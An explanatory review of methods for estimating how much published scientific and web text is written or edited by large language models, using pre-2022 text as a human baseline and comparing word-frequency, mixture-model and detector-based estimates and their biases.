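# Pre-2022 text as the baseline for measuring how much writing involves AI

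## What old text is used for when AI writing is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that generate or revise text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, scientists, companies and website owners have used LLMs to draft, translate and polish a good part of what they publish. Researchers use the term prevalence for the share of a body of text that an LLM wrote or edited. They can't observe prevalence directly, because published text seldom carries a reliable label of how it was written. Instead, they compare recent text with text from before LLMs were in wide use, which they treat as a record of how people write without them (a pre-LLM baseline).

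Authors disclose LLM use too rarely for their statements to show how common it is. During 2023 academic publishers settled on allowing LLM help as long as authors acknowledged it. Yet Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, cites a count of fewer than 500 papers with such an acknowledgement that year in two large indexes of journal articles. In surveys from around that time, perhaps 25–30% of researchers said they had used LLM tools on manuscripts. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a Stanford dissertation, reports a manual check of 200 randomly chosen computer science papers from February 2024, of which two disclosed LLM use. A few authors reveal their use by accidentally leaving in a phrase like "As an AI language model", but Gray puts these at a few dozen cases among several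 million papers a year.

Judging a single text by its style is also risky. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial AI detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) described the case in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They treat a detector's score as a noisy measurement of AI use, which can't be observed directly. Errors matter less across millions of texts, provided researchers know their size and direction. To estimate these, researchers need text whose origin they can be fairly sure of.

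### Three uses of a baseline

Old text can serve as a sample of human writing. Liang counted how often each word appeared in sentences from 2020 scientific papers, then had an LLM reduce human paragraphs to outlines and expand them back into paragraphs, and counted the words in those too. Liang then used a statistical model to find the mix of human and LLM sentences that best fit the papers from a later month. For computer science abstracts in September 2024, the best fit was 22.5% LLM sentences. The human sample has to be old because nobody could be sure that a present-day sample was free of LLM writing. Old papers can also be used to produce the LLM sample. *Beyond Via* (2026) simulates LLM use on 2,000 papers from January to October 2022, so that the original and LLM versions cover the same subjects.

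Some researchers use old text to estimate how people would be writing now if the slow changes of earlier years had continued. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked the share of biomedical abstracts that contain the word "these". They fitted a straight line to the 60 months from 2018 to 2022 and extended it. For December 2025 the line gives 33%, but the actual share was 50%, and they attribute the 17-percentage-point gap to LLMs. Extending the line matters because word use also changes without AI. Gray found that the share of papers containing "additionally" had been growing for years before ChatGPT, by as much as 9% in a single year. A baseline fixed at 2016 would have attributed all of that growth to AI.

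Old text is also used to test detectors, programs that label a single text as human or AI-written. Visokay and colleagues ran theirs on web pages from 30 snapshots taken between 2019 and 2021 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. Hardly anyone was publishing LLM text then, so they count the flags on those pages as mistakes. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages, although they had set it to flag only 1% of the human text in a standard benchmark. They use the error rate from the old pages to correct their later figures.

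A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI texts it catches. Researchers can use old text to measure the false-positive rate but not the sensitivity, because old text contains almost no AI writing. To measure sensitivity, they need samples they know a model produced. On one collection of such samples, the Pangram model caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts.

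With those two rates, the share of pages flagged can differ from the share that involve AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 English pages involve AI. The detector flags about 72 of them, plus about 40 of the 900 human pages, for a total of roughly 11%. This is close to the true 10% only because the 40 false flags nearly offset the 28 AI pages it misses. If 300 pages involve AI, the detector flags only about 25% of all pages, and if none do, it still flags 4.5%. A raw count therefore overstates prevalence while AI text is rare and understates it once AI text is common, so it can also misstate how fast prevalence is changing.

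### Where the baseline ends

There is no agreed cutoff date for human-written text. Liang fitted the word-frequency model only on papers from 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT, so they could have contained little LLM text. This also left the papers from 2021 and 2022 for testing the model on later human writing. For this test, Liang took 3,000 papers from 1 January to 29 November 2022 and mixed in known amounts of LLM text. The model estimated the share of LLM text to within 3.5 percentage points.

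An early cut-off can introduce error, though, because language changes between the baseline and the text under study. For November 2022, the last month before ChatGPT, Liang's model estimated 2.4% LLM sentences in computer science, 2.5% in mathematics and 3.4% in a group of Nature journals. Liang interprets these as false positives. An error of this size matters little for computer science abstracts, where the estimate reached 22.5% two years later. The mathematics estimate had reached only 7.7% by then, so an error of 2.5 points would be about a third of it.

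A study of peer reviews in the same dissertation shows the drift year by year. One version of the model estimated AI involvement at 0.3% for reviews at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, then 1.1%, 2.1% and 3.7% in the next three years, all before ChatGPT. The estimates alone don't show whether reviewers' vocabulary was moving towards words that LLMs favour or some reviewers were already using earlier tools.

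Visokay and colleagues end their control period at January 2022, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, the generation behind the first ChatGPT, were coming into circulation. They accept that the older GPT-2 and GPT-3 had put some text on the web before that. Flagging such text in the control period counts as a detector mistake, which makes the false-positive rate look too high and lowers the estimate of prevalence. The newest control pages are also more than four years older than the pages of August 2026, and the detector's error rates may be different on recent human-written pages. To allow for this, the team's model lets the error rates shift once after the control period.

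Other studies extend the baseline to around ChatGPT's release. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, use 30 November 2022, the day of the release, as the dividing date. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, use papers from 2020 to 2022 to evaluate and correct their detector estimates, and Holzwarth and colleagues also include all of 2022, even December. A late cut-off provides more data and a shorter period to extrapolate over. However, some text from 2022 may already have been written with LLM help, which would raise the supposedly human frequencies and lower the final estimate.

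That danger is smaller in journals, because a paper published in December 2022 was usually finished months earlier. For the same reason, some papers published after the cutoff were written before it. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, built their trend from 2021 and 2022 and compared it with 2024. They left 2023 out of the baseline because LLMs might already have affected it. They also note that fields with faster publication will show a rise sooner, even if all fields adopted the tools at the same time.

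Some studies include very little text from before ChatGPT. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled new websites from August 2022 onwards, which leaves about four months of data to show how their detector behaves on text from before ChatGPT.

The right cutoff date also depends on which tools count as assistance. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which examines whether an author's native language still leaves traces in English papers, divides papers into three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 onward. The first boundary marks the arrival of Google's neural machine translation in 2016. For a question about translated prose, a 2019 paper is therefore not a clean example of unaided writing, though it would count as one in every other study here.

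### What the percentages count

Published figures range from 10% to 89%. They come from different kinds of writing and different months, and they count different things.

| Study | Unit | What counts as AI | Which text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | Sentences | Substantial changes, beyond spelling and grammar | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | 22.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Whole papers | LLM writing or editing in any main section | Open-access biomedical papers, December 2025 | 89% |
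| Dolezal and colleagues | Websites | Generated or assisted | Newly published, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Web pages | Written or substantially edited | All English pages sampled, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Web pages | Written or substantially edited | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages | Generated or revised | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | about 24% |

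The choice of unit can change a figure greatly. If every author in a field had an LLM write one sentence in five, the prevalence would be 20% of sentences and 100% of papers. Length also affects the figure, because a longer document has more places where signs of an LLM can appear. In December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM help in 54% of whole Methods sections, but in only 32% of random 255-word pieces from those sections. The figure for abstracts, which are about as short as those pieces, was 68%. The 89% in the table means that nearly all papers had some LLM help somewhere, not that LLMs wrote nearly all of the biomedical literature.

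Every figure in the table includes AI-edited text as well as fully generated text, but the studies differ on how much editing counts. When Liang had an LLM proofread human abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point, so using ChatGPT just to fix grammar barely affects it. The detector Pew Research Center used scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew counts every page at 0.2 or above. Dolezal and colleagues plot fully generated sites separately from the combined total, which is more useful because readers worried about machine-written websites want a different number from readers curious about editing habits.

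News coverage has mostly confused all text now online with new text. Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* and The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) report on the same Pew study. The 10% figure covers all English pages in the sample, many of them older than ChatGPT. Slashdot's headline is wrong about web pages in general, because the one-third figure covers only pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

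The two quantities can also move differently. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of text on the web as a whole grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. They also cite work by the firm Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. These findings need not conflict, because if a steady third of each month's new pages involve AI, the share in the whole archive keeps rising towards a third as new pages are added.

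Estimates can differ even when their definitions match. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages in August 2026, while Pew reports 10% for English pages a month earlier, using the same archive and the same Pangram model. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, added a second detector and corrected for both kinds of detector error, whereas Pew reported the share of pages flagged. It isn't clear how much of the threefold gap these choices can explain.

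### The central assumption

All these methods assume that people working without AI would write today as the old text predicts. Holzwarth and colleagues state that their estimate depends on this assumption, as does every other approach that relies on word frequencies. The assumption is hard to test because a test would need current writing known to have had no AI help, and researchers turned to old text because they lacked such writing.

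An error in the baseline carries directly into the estimate of AI use. In the "these" example, if unaided authors would by now have used the word in 38% of abstracts instead of 33%, the gap that LLMs have to explain shrinks from 17 points to 12. If they would have used it in only 28%, the gap grows to 22. A baseline that underestimates how often people would use a word therefore leads to an overestimate of AI use, and vice versa. Detector-based estimates assume instead that the rate of false flags on human text has stayed the same. If today's human pages trigger more false flags than the old ones did, the extra flags are counted as AI text.

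Several things could make the prediction wrong. Some of the old text may have been written with machine help or carry a false date. Style was changing before 2022, and the trend may have shifted since then for reasons unrelated to AI. The mix of topics, authors and venues changes from year to year, as do journals' rules for authors. People may also pick up LLMs' word choices from reading their output, which would inflate an estimate based on those words, or avoid words that now look suspicious, which would lower it. Holzwarth and colleagues consider it unclear which effect is stronger.

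## Counting words against their earlier trend

The simplest way to measure AI use with old text is to count words and compare the counts with their earlier trend, as in the example of "these". Kobak and colleagues took the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier years. A word's projected frequency is its counterfactual frequency, or how often it would appear today if LLMs didn't exist.

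This method doesn't require samples of LLM writing, so researchers don't have to guess which models scientists use or how they prompt them. But the result depends on how researchers project the earlier trend and how they convert the excess words into a share of papers. For biomedical writing from 2024, such estimates range from 13.5% of abstracts to 52% of full papers.

### From word counts to a lower bound

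Kobak and colleagues used 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. They first removed text that doesn't belong to the abstracts, such as copyright lines and "How to cite this article", because when a journal starts adding a line like that, the words in that line suddenly seem more common. Then, for each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contain it at least once, so an abstract that repeats "crucial" five times counts the same as one that uses it once.

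A word's expected frequency in 2024 is its 2022 frequency plus twice the rise from 2021 to 2022. If the word became rarer between those years, its expected frequency is the 2022 value. This gives a higher expected frequency, and so a smaller apparent excess, than projecting a further fall would.

They measured the excess in two ways. Dividing the observed frequency by the expected one gives a ratio, which is useful for finding rare words that LLMs favor. "Delves", for example, appeared 28 times as often as expected. Subtracting the expected frequency from the observed one gives the frequency gap, which is larger for common words. For "potential", the gap was 5.2 percentage points. If LLMs caused the whole gap, at least 5.2% of the abstracts from 2024 were written with their help. The true share would be higher, because the gap doesn't count LLM-assisted abstracts that don't contain "potential"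 or whose authors would have used the word anyway.

Many words become more common because the subjects of research change. In 2017 "zika" appeared 40 times as often as its trend predicted, because of an epidemic. The team therefore took the 900 words that had risen unusually in any year since 2013 and sorted them by hand into topic words and style words, without seeing the year in which each word rose. A style word such as "notably" or "intricate" fits a paper on any subject, so a new disease or technique gives authors little reason to use it more. Of the 454 words that rose unusually in 2024, 379 were style words, and the team used only these to estimate LLM use. This removes most of the risk of mistaking a research trend for LLM use, though authors' style can also change without AI.

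Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, separated style from topic with less hand-sorting. They accepted a word only if its use had spread across all eight subject areas of astronomy in their catalog. This excluded the vocabulary of pulsar timing, which became more common after a 2023 discovery about gravitational waves. They chose 34 words using data from 2023 and 2024, and 32 of them were still more than 20% above their projected frequency in 2025 and 2026. The later data are a useful check because any list of words chosen for having risen will include some that rose by chance, and a chance rise would probably have faded.

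A single word picks out few abstracts, so Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contain at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer style words, each in fewer than 2% of abstracts, gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points. A separate set of ten common words, among them "across", "crucial" and "within", gave 13.4. They averaged the two into a lower bound of 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year. The close agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because both estimates use the same abstracts and the same two baseline years, and the team adjusted the ten common words by hand to make the gap as large as possible.

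### Why the gaps can't simply be added up

In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked twelve LLM-associated words and their variants in six databases and in the full text of 2.4 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Of the papers that used "delve", 7% also used "underscore" in 2022 and 59% did in 2024. Adding up each word's gap from its earlier trend would therefore count many papers several times. Counting the papers that use at least one of the words avoids this.

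The clustering is also evidence that the words have a common source. If a dozen words had come into fashion separately, they would have become more common without appearing together so much more often in the same papers. The clustering doesn't prove that LLMs were used on the text, since authors who read a lot of LLM prose might pick up several of its words together. Kousha and Thelwall say that their data can't separate these explanations, and they give no overall estimate of prevalence. Their most striking word is "underscore", which rose from 3.6% of PubMed Central papers in 2022 to about 20% in 2024. If its use would otherwise have stayed at the 2022 level, this rise implies that 16% or more of the 2024 papers were LLM-assisted.

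They also compared each of the twelve words with an ordinary synonym, to see whether the rise was specific to LLM vocabulary. In the titles, abstracts and keywords of Scopus, another large index, "delve" rose by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024, and "investigate" by only 9%. The contrast is weaker for other pairs. "Enhance", the ordinary counterpart of "heighten", rose from 9.6% to 18.8% of papers, a bigger rise in percentage points than any of the twelve LLM words had. LLMs probably overuse "enhance" too, and Gray uses it as a marker. A comparison word shows what would have happened without LLMs only if LLMs don't affect its frequency, and it's hard to be sure of that for any word that can replace a marker.

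### From a lower bound to an estimate

The frequency gap understates LLM use because some texts would have contained the word anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues correct for this with a little algebra. Let β be the share of texts that are LLM-assisted. Let p_human be the share of unaided texts that contain a given word, p_LLM the share of LLM-assisted texts that contain it, and q the share of all texts that do. Every text is either unaided or assisted, so

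```
q = (1 − β) p_human + β p_LLM
```

Solving for β gives

```
β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)
```

Researchers can count q and project p_human from earlier years. They can't observe p_LLM, but since it's a share it can't be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

```
β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)
```

In the "these" example, with an expected share of 33% and a gap of 17 points, the improved bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

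In the same calculation for 100 abstracts, 33 would have contained "these" without LLMs, and 67 would not. LLMs added the word to 17 of those 67, so authors used an LLM on at least 25% of them. The formula then applies the same 25% to the other 33, which would contain "these" whether or not their authors used an LLM.

### Why pooling words helps

The single-word figure of 25% is still far too low if many LLM-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Using a larger set of words avoids this problem. Suppose that half of all abstracts are LLM-assisted, and that each marker word appears in 5% of the unaided abstracts and 20% of the assisted ones, independently of the other words. The table gives the share of abstracts with at least one word from the set.

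| Words in the set | Unaided abstracts | Assisted abstracts | All abstracts | Frequency gap | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5 points | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 65% | 25 points | 41% |
| 30 | 79% | 99.9% | 89% | 11 points | 50% |

With thirty words, nearly every assisted abstract contains at least one, so setting p_LLM to 1 is almost correct and the bound reaches the true figure of 50%. The plain gap has shrunk, because most unaided abstracts also contain at least one of the words. Researchers who use only the gap therefore have to stop at a moderate number of words, which leaves many assisted texts uncounted.

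Holzwarth and colleagues sort the 379 style words from the earlier study by frequency and form 19 sets, each containing all the words below some frequency threshold. For each set they extend a line to 2025, as they did for "these" but with yearly figures, and calculate the bound. They discard sets with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and keep the one with the highest bound. Rare words alone give weak bounds. The 200 rarest gave only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, less than "these" gave by itself. The highest bounds usually came from sets so large that almost every text contained one of the words. In that case p_LLM must also be close to 1, so the team treats the result as an estimate of LLM use rather than a minimum.

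For full papers, the estimate is 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with 89% in December 2025. For abstracts from 2024, it is 31%, more than twice the earlier estimate of 13.5%. The two studies use different calculations and different samples, and the newer one covers only open-access papers with the standard Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion sections. According to 王 (2026), a China Science Daily report titled *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance"), Kobak, who worked on both studies, at first thought the team had miscalculated. Other researchers in the report found such high use plausible but warned that the sample may not represent all of science.

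### What the simulation can and can't validate

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial data. They generated 100,000 texts from before LLMs and 100,000 from after, with 500 marker words. They made a known share of the later texts LLM-assisted, and the assisted texts contained each marker word at 1.5 to 6 times the human rate. The estimator came within two percentage points of the true share at every level of use. This is good evidence that the algebra works and that picking the highest of several bounds doesn't raise the result much.

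The simulation doesn't include a trend, though. Its unaided later texts use each word at the same underlying rate as the earlier texts, and the estimator uses the earlier frequencies as its expected values, so the simulation doesn't test extending a line from 2022 to 2025. A more elaborate simulation wouldn't solve the problem, because its designers would have to decide how unaided writing changes after 2022, which nobody knows. The published standard errors have the same limit, because they include the scatter of the yearly points around the line but are calculated on the assumption that the line continues straight.

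An error in the expected frequency also matters more for large sets of words. Holzwarth and colleagues report that 95% of full papers in 2025 contained at least one word from a set of 251, and they estimate LLM use at 68%. Those figures imply an expected share of about 84% without LLMs. If the true share without LLMs were 88%, the estimate would fall to 58%, and if it were 80%, the estimate would rise to 75%. An error of four points in the expected share therefore shifts the estimate by seven to ten points. For "these" alone, raising the expected share by four points lowers the bound only from 25% to 21%.

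By the same figures, the estimate of two thirds or more comes from only about 16 of every 100 papers. The other 84 would have contained a marker word even without LLMs, so finding one there isn't evidence of LLM use. About 11 of the 16 contain a marker word that the trend doesn't explain, and the formula assumes the same proportion for the other 84.

This is safe only if authors who would have written without marker words are no more likely to use an LLM than everyone else. Suppose that half of all authors use a marker word in 90% of their papers, and the other half in 50%, for an average of 70%. If everyone in the second half starts using an LLM and always ends up with a marker word, the overall share rises to 95%. Half of all authors now use an LLM, but the formula divides the 25-point rise by the 30% of papers expected to lack marker words, and gives 83%. The 25-point rise alone would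 still be a valid lower bound. Holzwarth and colleagues found higher estimated use in countries whose papers contained fewer marker words before LLMs, so the formula may well overestimate real use. Their simulation couldn't show this error, because all its unaided texts have the same chance of containing a given word.

The estimate can also be too low, because p_LLM can be below 1 even for a large set of marker words. For example, an author who lets an LLM revise two paragraphs may end up with none of these words. Nobody has measured which of these errors is larger.

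### Longer papers contain more words

Full papers create another difficulty because a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. If papers grow longer, marker words will appear in more of them even if nobody's style changes. Saad and Ting tested this on astronomy papers, whose median length grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. They applied Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator to 38 marker words and got 47% for 2025. They got 51% for ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "observed", although the estimate should have been near zero because there is no reason to expect LLMs to overuse those words.

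Part of that failure may come from the choice of neutral words. Almost every astronomy paper contains at least one of them, such as "galaxy", "measured" or "observed". When the expected share is 98% and the actual share is 99%, the formula returns 50%, so a tiny change produces a large estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues discard sets of words whose estimates are that unstable. However, Saad and Ting got a similar result with fifteen ordinary academic words, such as "substantial" and "reliable", which they had chosen to match the marker words in frequency.

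Holzwarth and colleagues don't report a test on neutral words, but growth in text length can't inflate their figures for random 255-word pieces. For pieces of Discussion sections from December 2025, the estimate was 68%, compared with 78% for whole Discussions. If the trend is right, at least two thirds of these papers involve an LLM. The higher estimate of 89% comes from full papers, and growth in length could account for some of the difference.

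Another solution is to count how often marker words occur per thousand words of text. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, did this for 7.3 million articles that four large publishers released between 2020 and 2025. Siler chose 228 words whose use had jumped after 2022 and scored each article by how often it used them. By this measure, 12% of articles showed LLM influence in 2023 and 57% in 2025.

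As Holzwarth and colleagues describe it, Siler's estimate comes from the overlap between the distributions of these rates before and after 2022. Suppose, as a simplified case, that among 100 old papers, 50 have a low rate of marker words, 40 a medium rate and 10 a high rate, while among 100 new papers the numbers are 30, 30 and 40. The old distribution can account for 30 low, 30 medium and 10 high papers among the new ones, which leaves 30 papers with a high rate to attribute to LLMs. But the new papers would have the same distribution if 40 of them were LLM-assisted, 34 with a high rate and 6 with a medium rate, and the other 60 followed the old pattern, with 30 low, 24 medium and 6 high. In that case, the method misses 10 assisted papers because their rates are also common among human authors.

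For this reason, Holzwarth and colleagues consider 57% an underestimate, which holds only if the old distribution still describes unaided writing.

### Counting surplus papers

Gray makes a more cautious estimate, using full-text searches in Dimensions, a database that covers all academic fields. Gray took marker words from earlier studies, leaving out those that authors had started to avoid. A paper counts if it contains at least two of eight words, among them "additionally", "crucial" and "pivotal". The largest yearly growth in the share of such papers up to 2022 was 11.5%, and Gray assumes the share would have grown that fast in both 2023 and 2024. This gives about 849,000 papers for 2024. The actual number was 1.58 million, and the surplus of about 731,000 is 12.2% of all papers that year.

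Gray checked the method on color words. The number of papers with at least two of "red", "blue" and "yellow" differed from the same rule's prediction by no more than 0.1% of the year's total papers. The test also covers longer papers and a growing share of papers with searchable full text, both of which could cause a false surplus. Only about one paper in eight contains at least two of the colors, so this is a fairer test than one using words that appear in almost every paper.

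Gray's estimate of 12% is far below Holzwarth and colleagues' 52% for the same year. Gray doesn't divide by the share of papers that would have had no markers without LLMs, but that share was about 86%, so doing so would raise the estimate only to 14%. The requirement that a paper contain two of eight marker words probably matters much more, because a paper can easily go through an LLM without picking up two of them. Gray also covers fields such as history and philosophy, where marker words rose least.

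### Three rules for the same word

The studies also extend the earlier trend in different ways. For example, a hypothetical word appears in 10% of papers in 2017 and 2018, 11% in 2019, 12% in 2020 and 2021, 13% in 2022, and 20% in 2024. The last two columns show the results if its 2022 share were 11% instead and the other years were unchanged.

| Rule | Expected in 2024 | Gap | Expected if 2022 had been 11% | Gap |
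|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues: 2022 value plus twice the last yearly rise | 15.0% | 5.0 points | 11.0% | 9.0 points |
| Holzwarth and colleagues: straight line fitted to 2018–2022 | 14.4% | 5.6 points | 12.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gray: largest yearly growth, repeated twice from 2022 | 15.7% | 4.3 points | 13.3% | 6.7 points |

Kobak and colleagues' rule is the most sensitive to a single year. When the 2022 value drops by two points, their expected value drops by four, and the gap between observed and expected frequency almost doubles. With more than a million abstracts a year, sampling error hardly affects a word's frequency, but a real, temporary change in 2022 would. The rule's advantage is that it responds faster than a line through five years when a trend has recently changed direction.

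Gray's rule gives the smallest gap in both cases. Few words repeat their fastest growth two years in a row, so the expected value will usually be too high and the estimate of LLM use too low. The rule suits a researcher who wants a lower bound on LLM use. It becomes less useful over longer periods because the growth compounds. At 10% a year, the expected share rises by a third in three years and by more than three quarters in six.

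Each of the three rules produces a single expected value. Saad and Ting instead continued the pre-2020 trend in astronomy papers in three ways and ran their own model with each. The model counts marker words in proportion to a paper's length. A straight-line extension gave an LLM-assisted share of 54% for 2025. Holding the expected frequency at its 2020 level gave about 80%, because the model then attributes every later rise to LLMs. Letting marker words drift only as much as neutral astronomy words had gave a result in between. The 26-point spread is much larger than the statistical uncertainty of the 54% figure, which is 8 points either way.

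Saad and Ting prefer the straight line because marker words were already becoming more common before 2020, and they know of no reason for that rise to have stopped. It also gives the lowest of their three results, so they call it the most conservative. The true figure could still be lower, because the rise may have sped up after 2020 even among authors writing without AI.

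## Modelling a corpus as a mix of human and machine text

Word counts alone don't show how often LLM-assisted texts contain a given word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore set this rate to 1, its maximum. A mixture model instead uses a rate that researchers measure in text they generate with an LLM.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed the method for peer reviews at machine learning conferences. They write P for the distribution of words in human text and Q for the distribution in LLM text. If α is the share of LLM text in a collection, the collection as a whole follows

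```
(1 − α)P + αQ
```

The method estimates P, the distribution of human text, from old reviews, and Q, the distribution of machine text, from reviews that an LLM wrote. It then finds the value of α, the share of machine text, that best fits the new reviews.

### Finding the share

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM sentences, and that it now appears in 1.8% of the sentences in new papers. Then

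```
α = (1.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.20
```

In 1,000 new sentences, the word would appear 8 times in the 800 human ones and 10 times in the 200 LLM ones, for a total of 18. This is the formula Holzwarth and colleagues use, but with a measured LLM rate. If that rate were set to 1, the same word would show only that α is at least 0.8%.

This estimate assumes the human rate is still 1%. If people writing without AI now use the word in 1.2% of sentences, α is 0.6/3.8, or about 16%. If their use has fallen to 0.8%, α is about 24%. Both figures assume the LLM rate stays at 5%, but an LLM that revises a draft starts from the author's words, so its rate may rise with the author's. If it multiplies the author's rate by five, a human rate of 1.2% means an LLM rate of 6%, and α drops to 12.5%.

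With many words, researchers need a way to combine the evidence. Liang and colleagues calculate how probable each sentence x would be if a human had written it. They multiply the human rates p(t) of all the words t in the sentence, and then multiply by 1 − p(t) for every word on their list that the sentence lacks:

```
P(x) = ∏ p(t) [words in x]  ×  ∏ (1 − p(t)) [words not in x]
```

They calculate Q(x) in the same way from the LLM rates. The estimate is the α between 0 and 1 that gives the new sentences the highest total log-likelihood:

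```
L(α) = Σ log( (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x) )
```

Suppose the list has two words, each appearing in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM sentences. A sentence that contains both is 25 times as probable under Q as under P. A sentence with one of them is about five times as probable, and a sentence with neither is slightly less probable. The method finds the share of LLM sentences that best fits how often each kind of sentence occurs, without labelling any individual sentence as human or LLM.

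Multiplying the rates assumes that words appear independently of each other, which isn't true of words in common phrases. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such simplifications add error. They measure the total error by mixing human and LLM text in known proportions and checking how closely the model's estimates match.

The estimate also depends on which words the model uses. For peer reviews, they removed technical terms and used only adjectives, because adjectives gave the most stable results. When they used adverbs instead, the model estimated the share of AI text at 19.9% when the true share was 25%.

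### Making the LLM sample

Liang and colleagues used about 40,000 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, as the human text. To produce the LLM text, they gave GPT-4 the text of a paper and told it to write a review under the usual headings. They chose the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because reviewers could have been using it at the time.

The estimate rose from 1.6% of sentences in reviews for ICLR 2023, which reviewers wrote before ChatGPT's release, to 10.6% a year later. At EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, the estimate was 16.9%, but there were no earlier reviews for comparison. The estimate for a group of Nature journals hardly changed, from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023.

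Scientific papers need a different procedure because an LLM given only a title will invent results. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues therefore had an LLM reduce human-written paragraphs to outlines, then expand the outlines into new paragraphs. The human and LLM versions have almost the same content, so technical terms should be about equally common in both and have little effect on α. The procedure also imitates a scientist who drafts the main points and has ChatGPT write the prose.

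The study covers 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, taken from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv and from 15 Nature journals. The team sampled up to 2,000 papers a month from each source or field. They fitted separate distributions for abstracts and introductions in each field, using human text from 2020 and the whole vocabulary. The figure of 22.5% for sentences in computer science abstracts in September 2024 comes from this study. The estimates were 19.6% for computer science introductions and 18.0% for electrical engineering abstracts.

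The 95% confidence interval for the 22.5% figure is 21.7% to 23.3%, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in P or Q.

### How large the baseline error is

The study's estimates for November 2022 range from 2.4% to 3.4%, depending on the field. They show roughly how far off the model is when the true share is near zero. Sampling noise can't explain them, because even the lowest confidence interval starts at 2.1%. Human vocabulary had probably changed a little since 2020, though the model may also have fitted imperfectly from the start.

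This error doesn't carry over in full to later estimates, because it affects only the human part of the mix. If the model gives b when there is no LLM text, it should give about α + (1 − α)b when the true share is α. Solving for α gives

```
α = (estimate − b) / (1 − b)
```

This lowers the September 2024 estimate for computer science abstracts from 22.5% to 20.6%. Liang and colleagues make a simpler correction, subtracting the false-positive rate, and get an increase of about 19%. Either correction may be too large, because they also found that the method underestimates high shares. In the ICLR tests, it estimated a true share of 22.5% as 21.1%. Subtracting the 1.6% it estimates when the true share is zero would lower that to 19.5%, three points below the true share.

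Estimating α on text from before ChatGPT also can't reveal every error in the baseline. The method doesn't allow α to fall below 0, so if people had been moving away from the words LLMs favor, the estimate would be close to zero and P would look accurate. The same drift would make later estimates of LLM use too low.

### From a two-year test to a six-year gap

Errors stayed under 3.5 points in the tests on known mixes, but those tests used text from 12 to 23 months after the end of the 2020 sample. The newest papers in the study come from 45 months after it. Applying the same P to papers from December 2026 would extend the gap to six years.

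The table shows how much this could matter for abstracts. The last column assumes that the error was zero at the end of 2020 and that, after November 2022, it kept growing at its average pace between those two dates.

| Abstracts | Estimate, September 2024 | Corrected by the November 2022 error | Corrected by an error that keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% | 20.6% | 18.7% |
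| Nature journals | 8.9% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

The conclusion that computer scientists were using LLMs heavily by 2024 holds either way. The smaller estimates are much less certain, since more than half of each could come from an outdated P. If the error kept growing at the same pace, it would reach about 10.6 points for the Nature journals by December 2026, which is more than their 2024 estimate.

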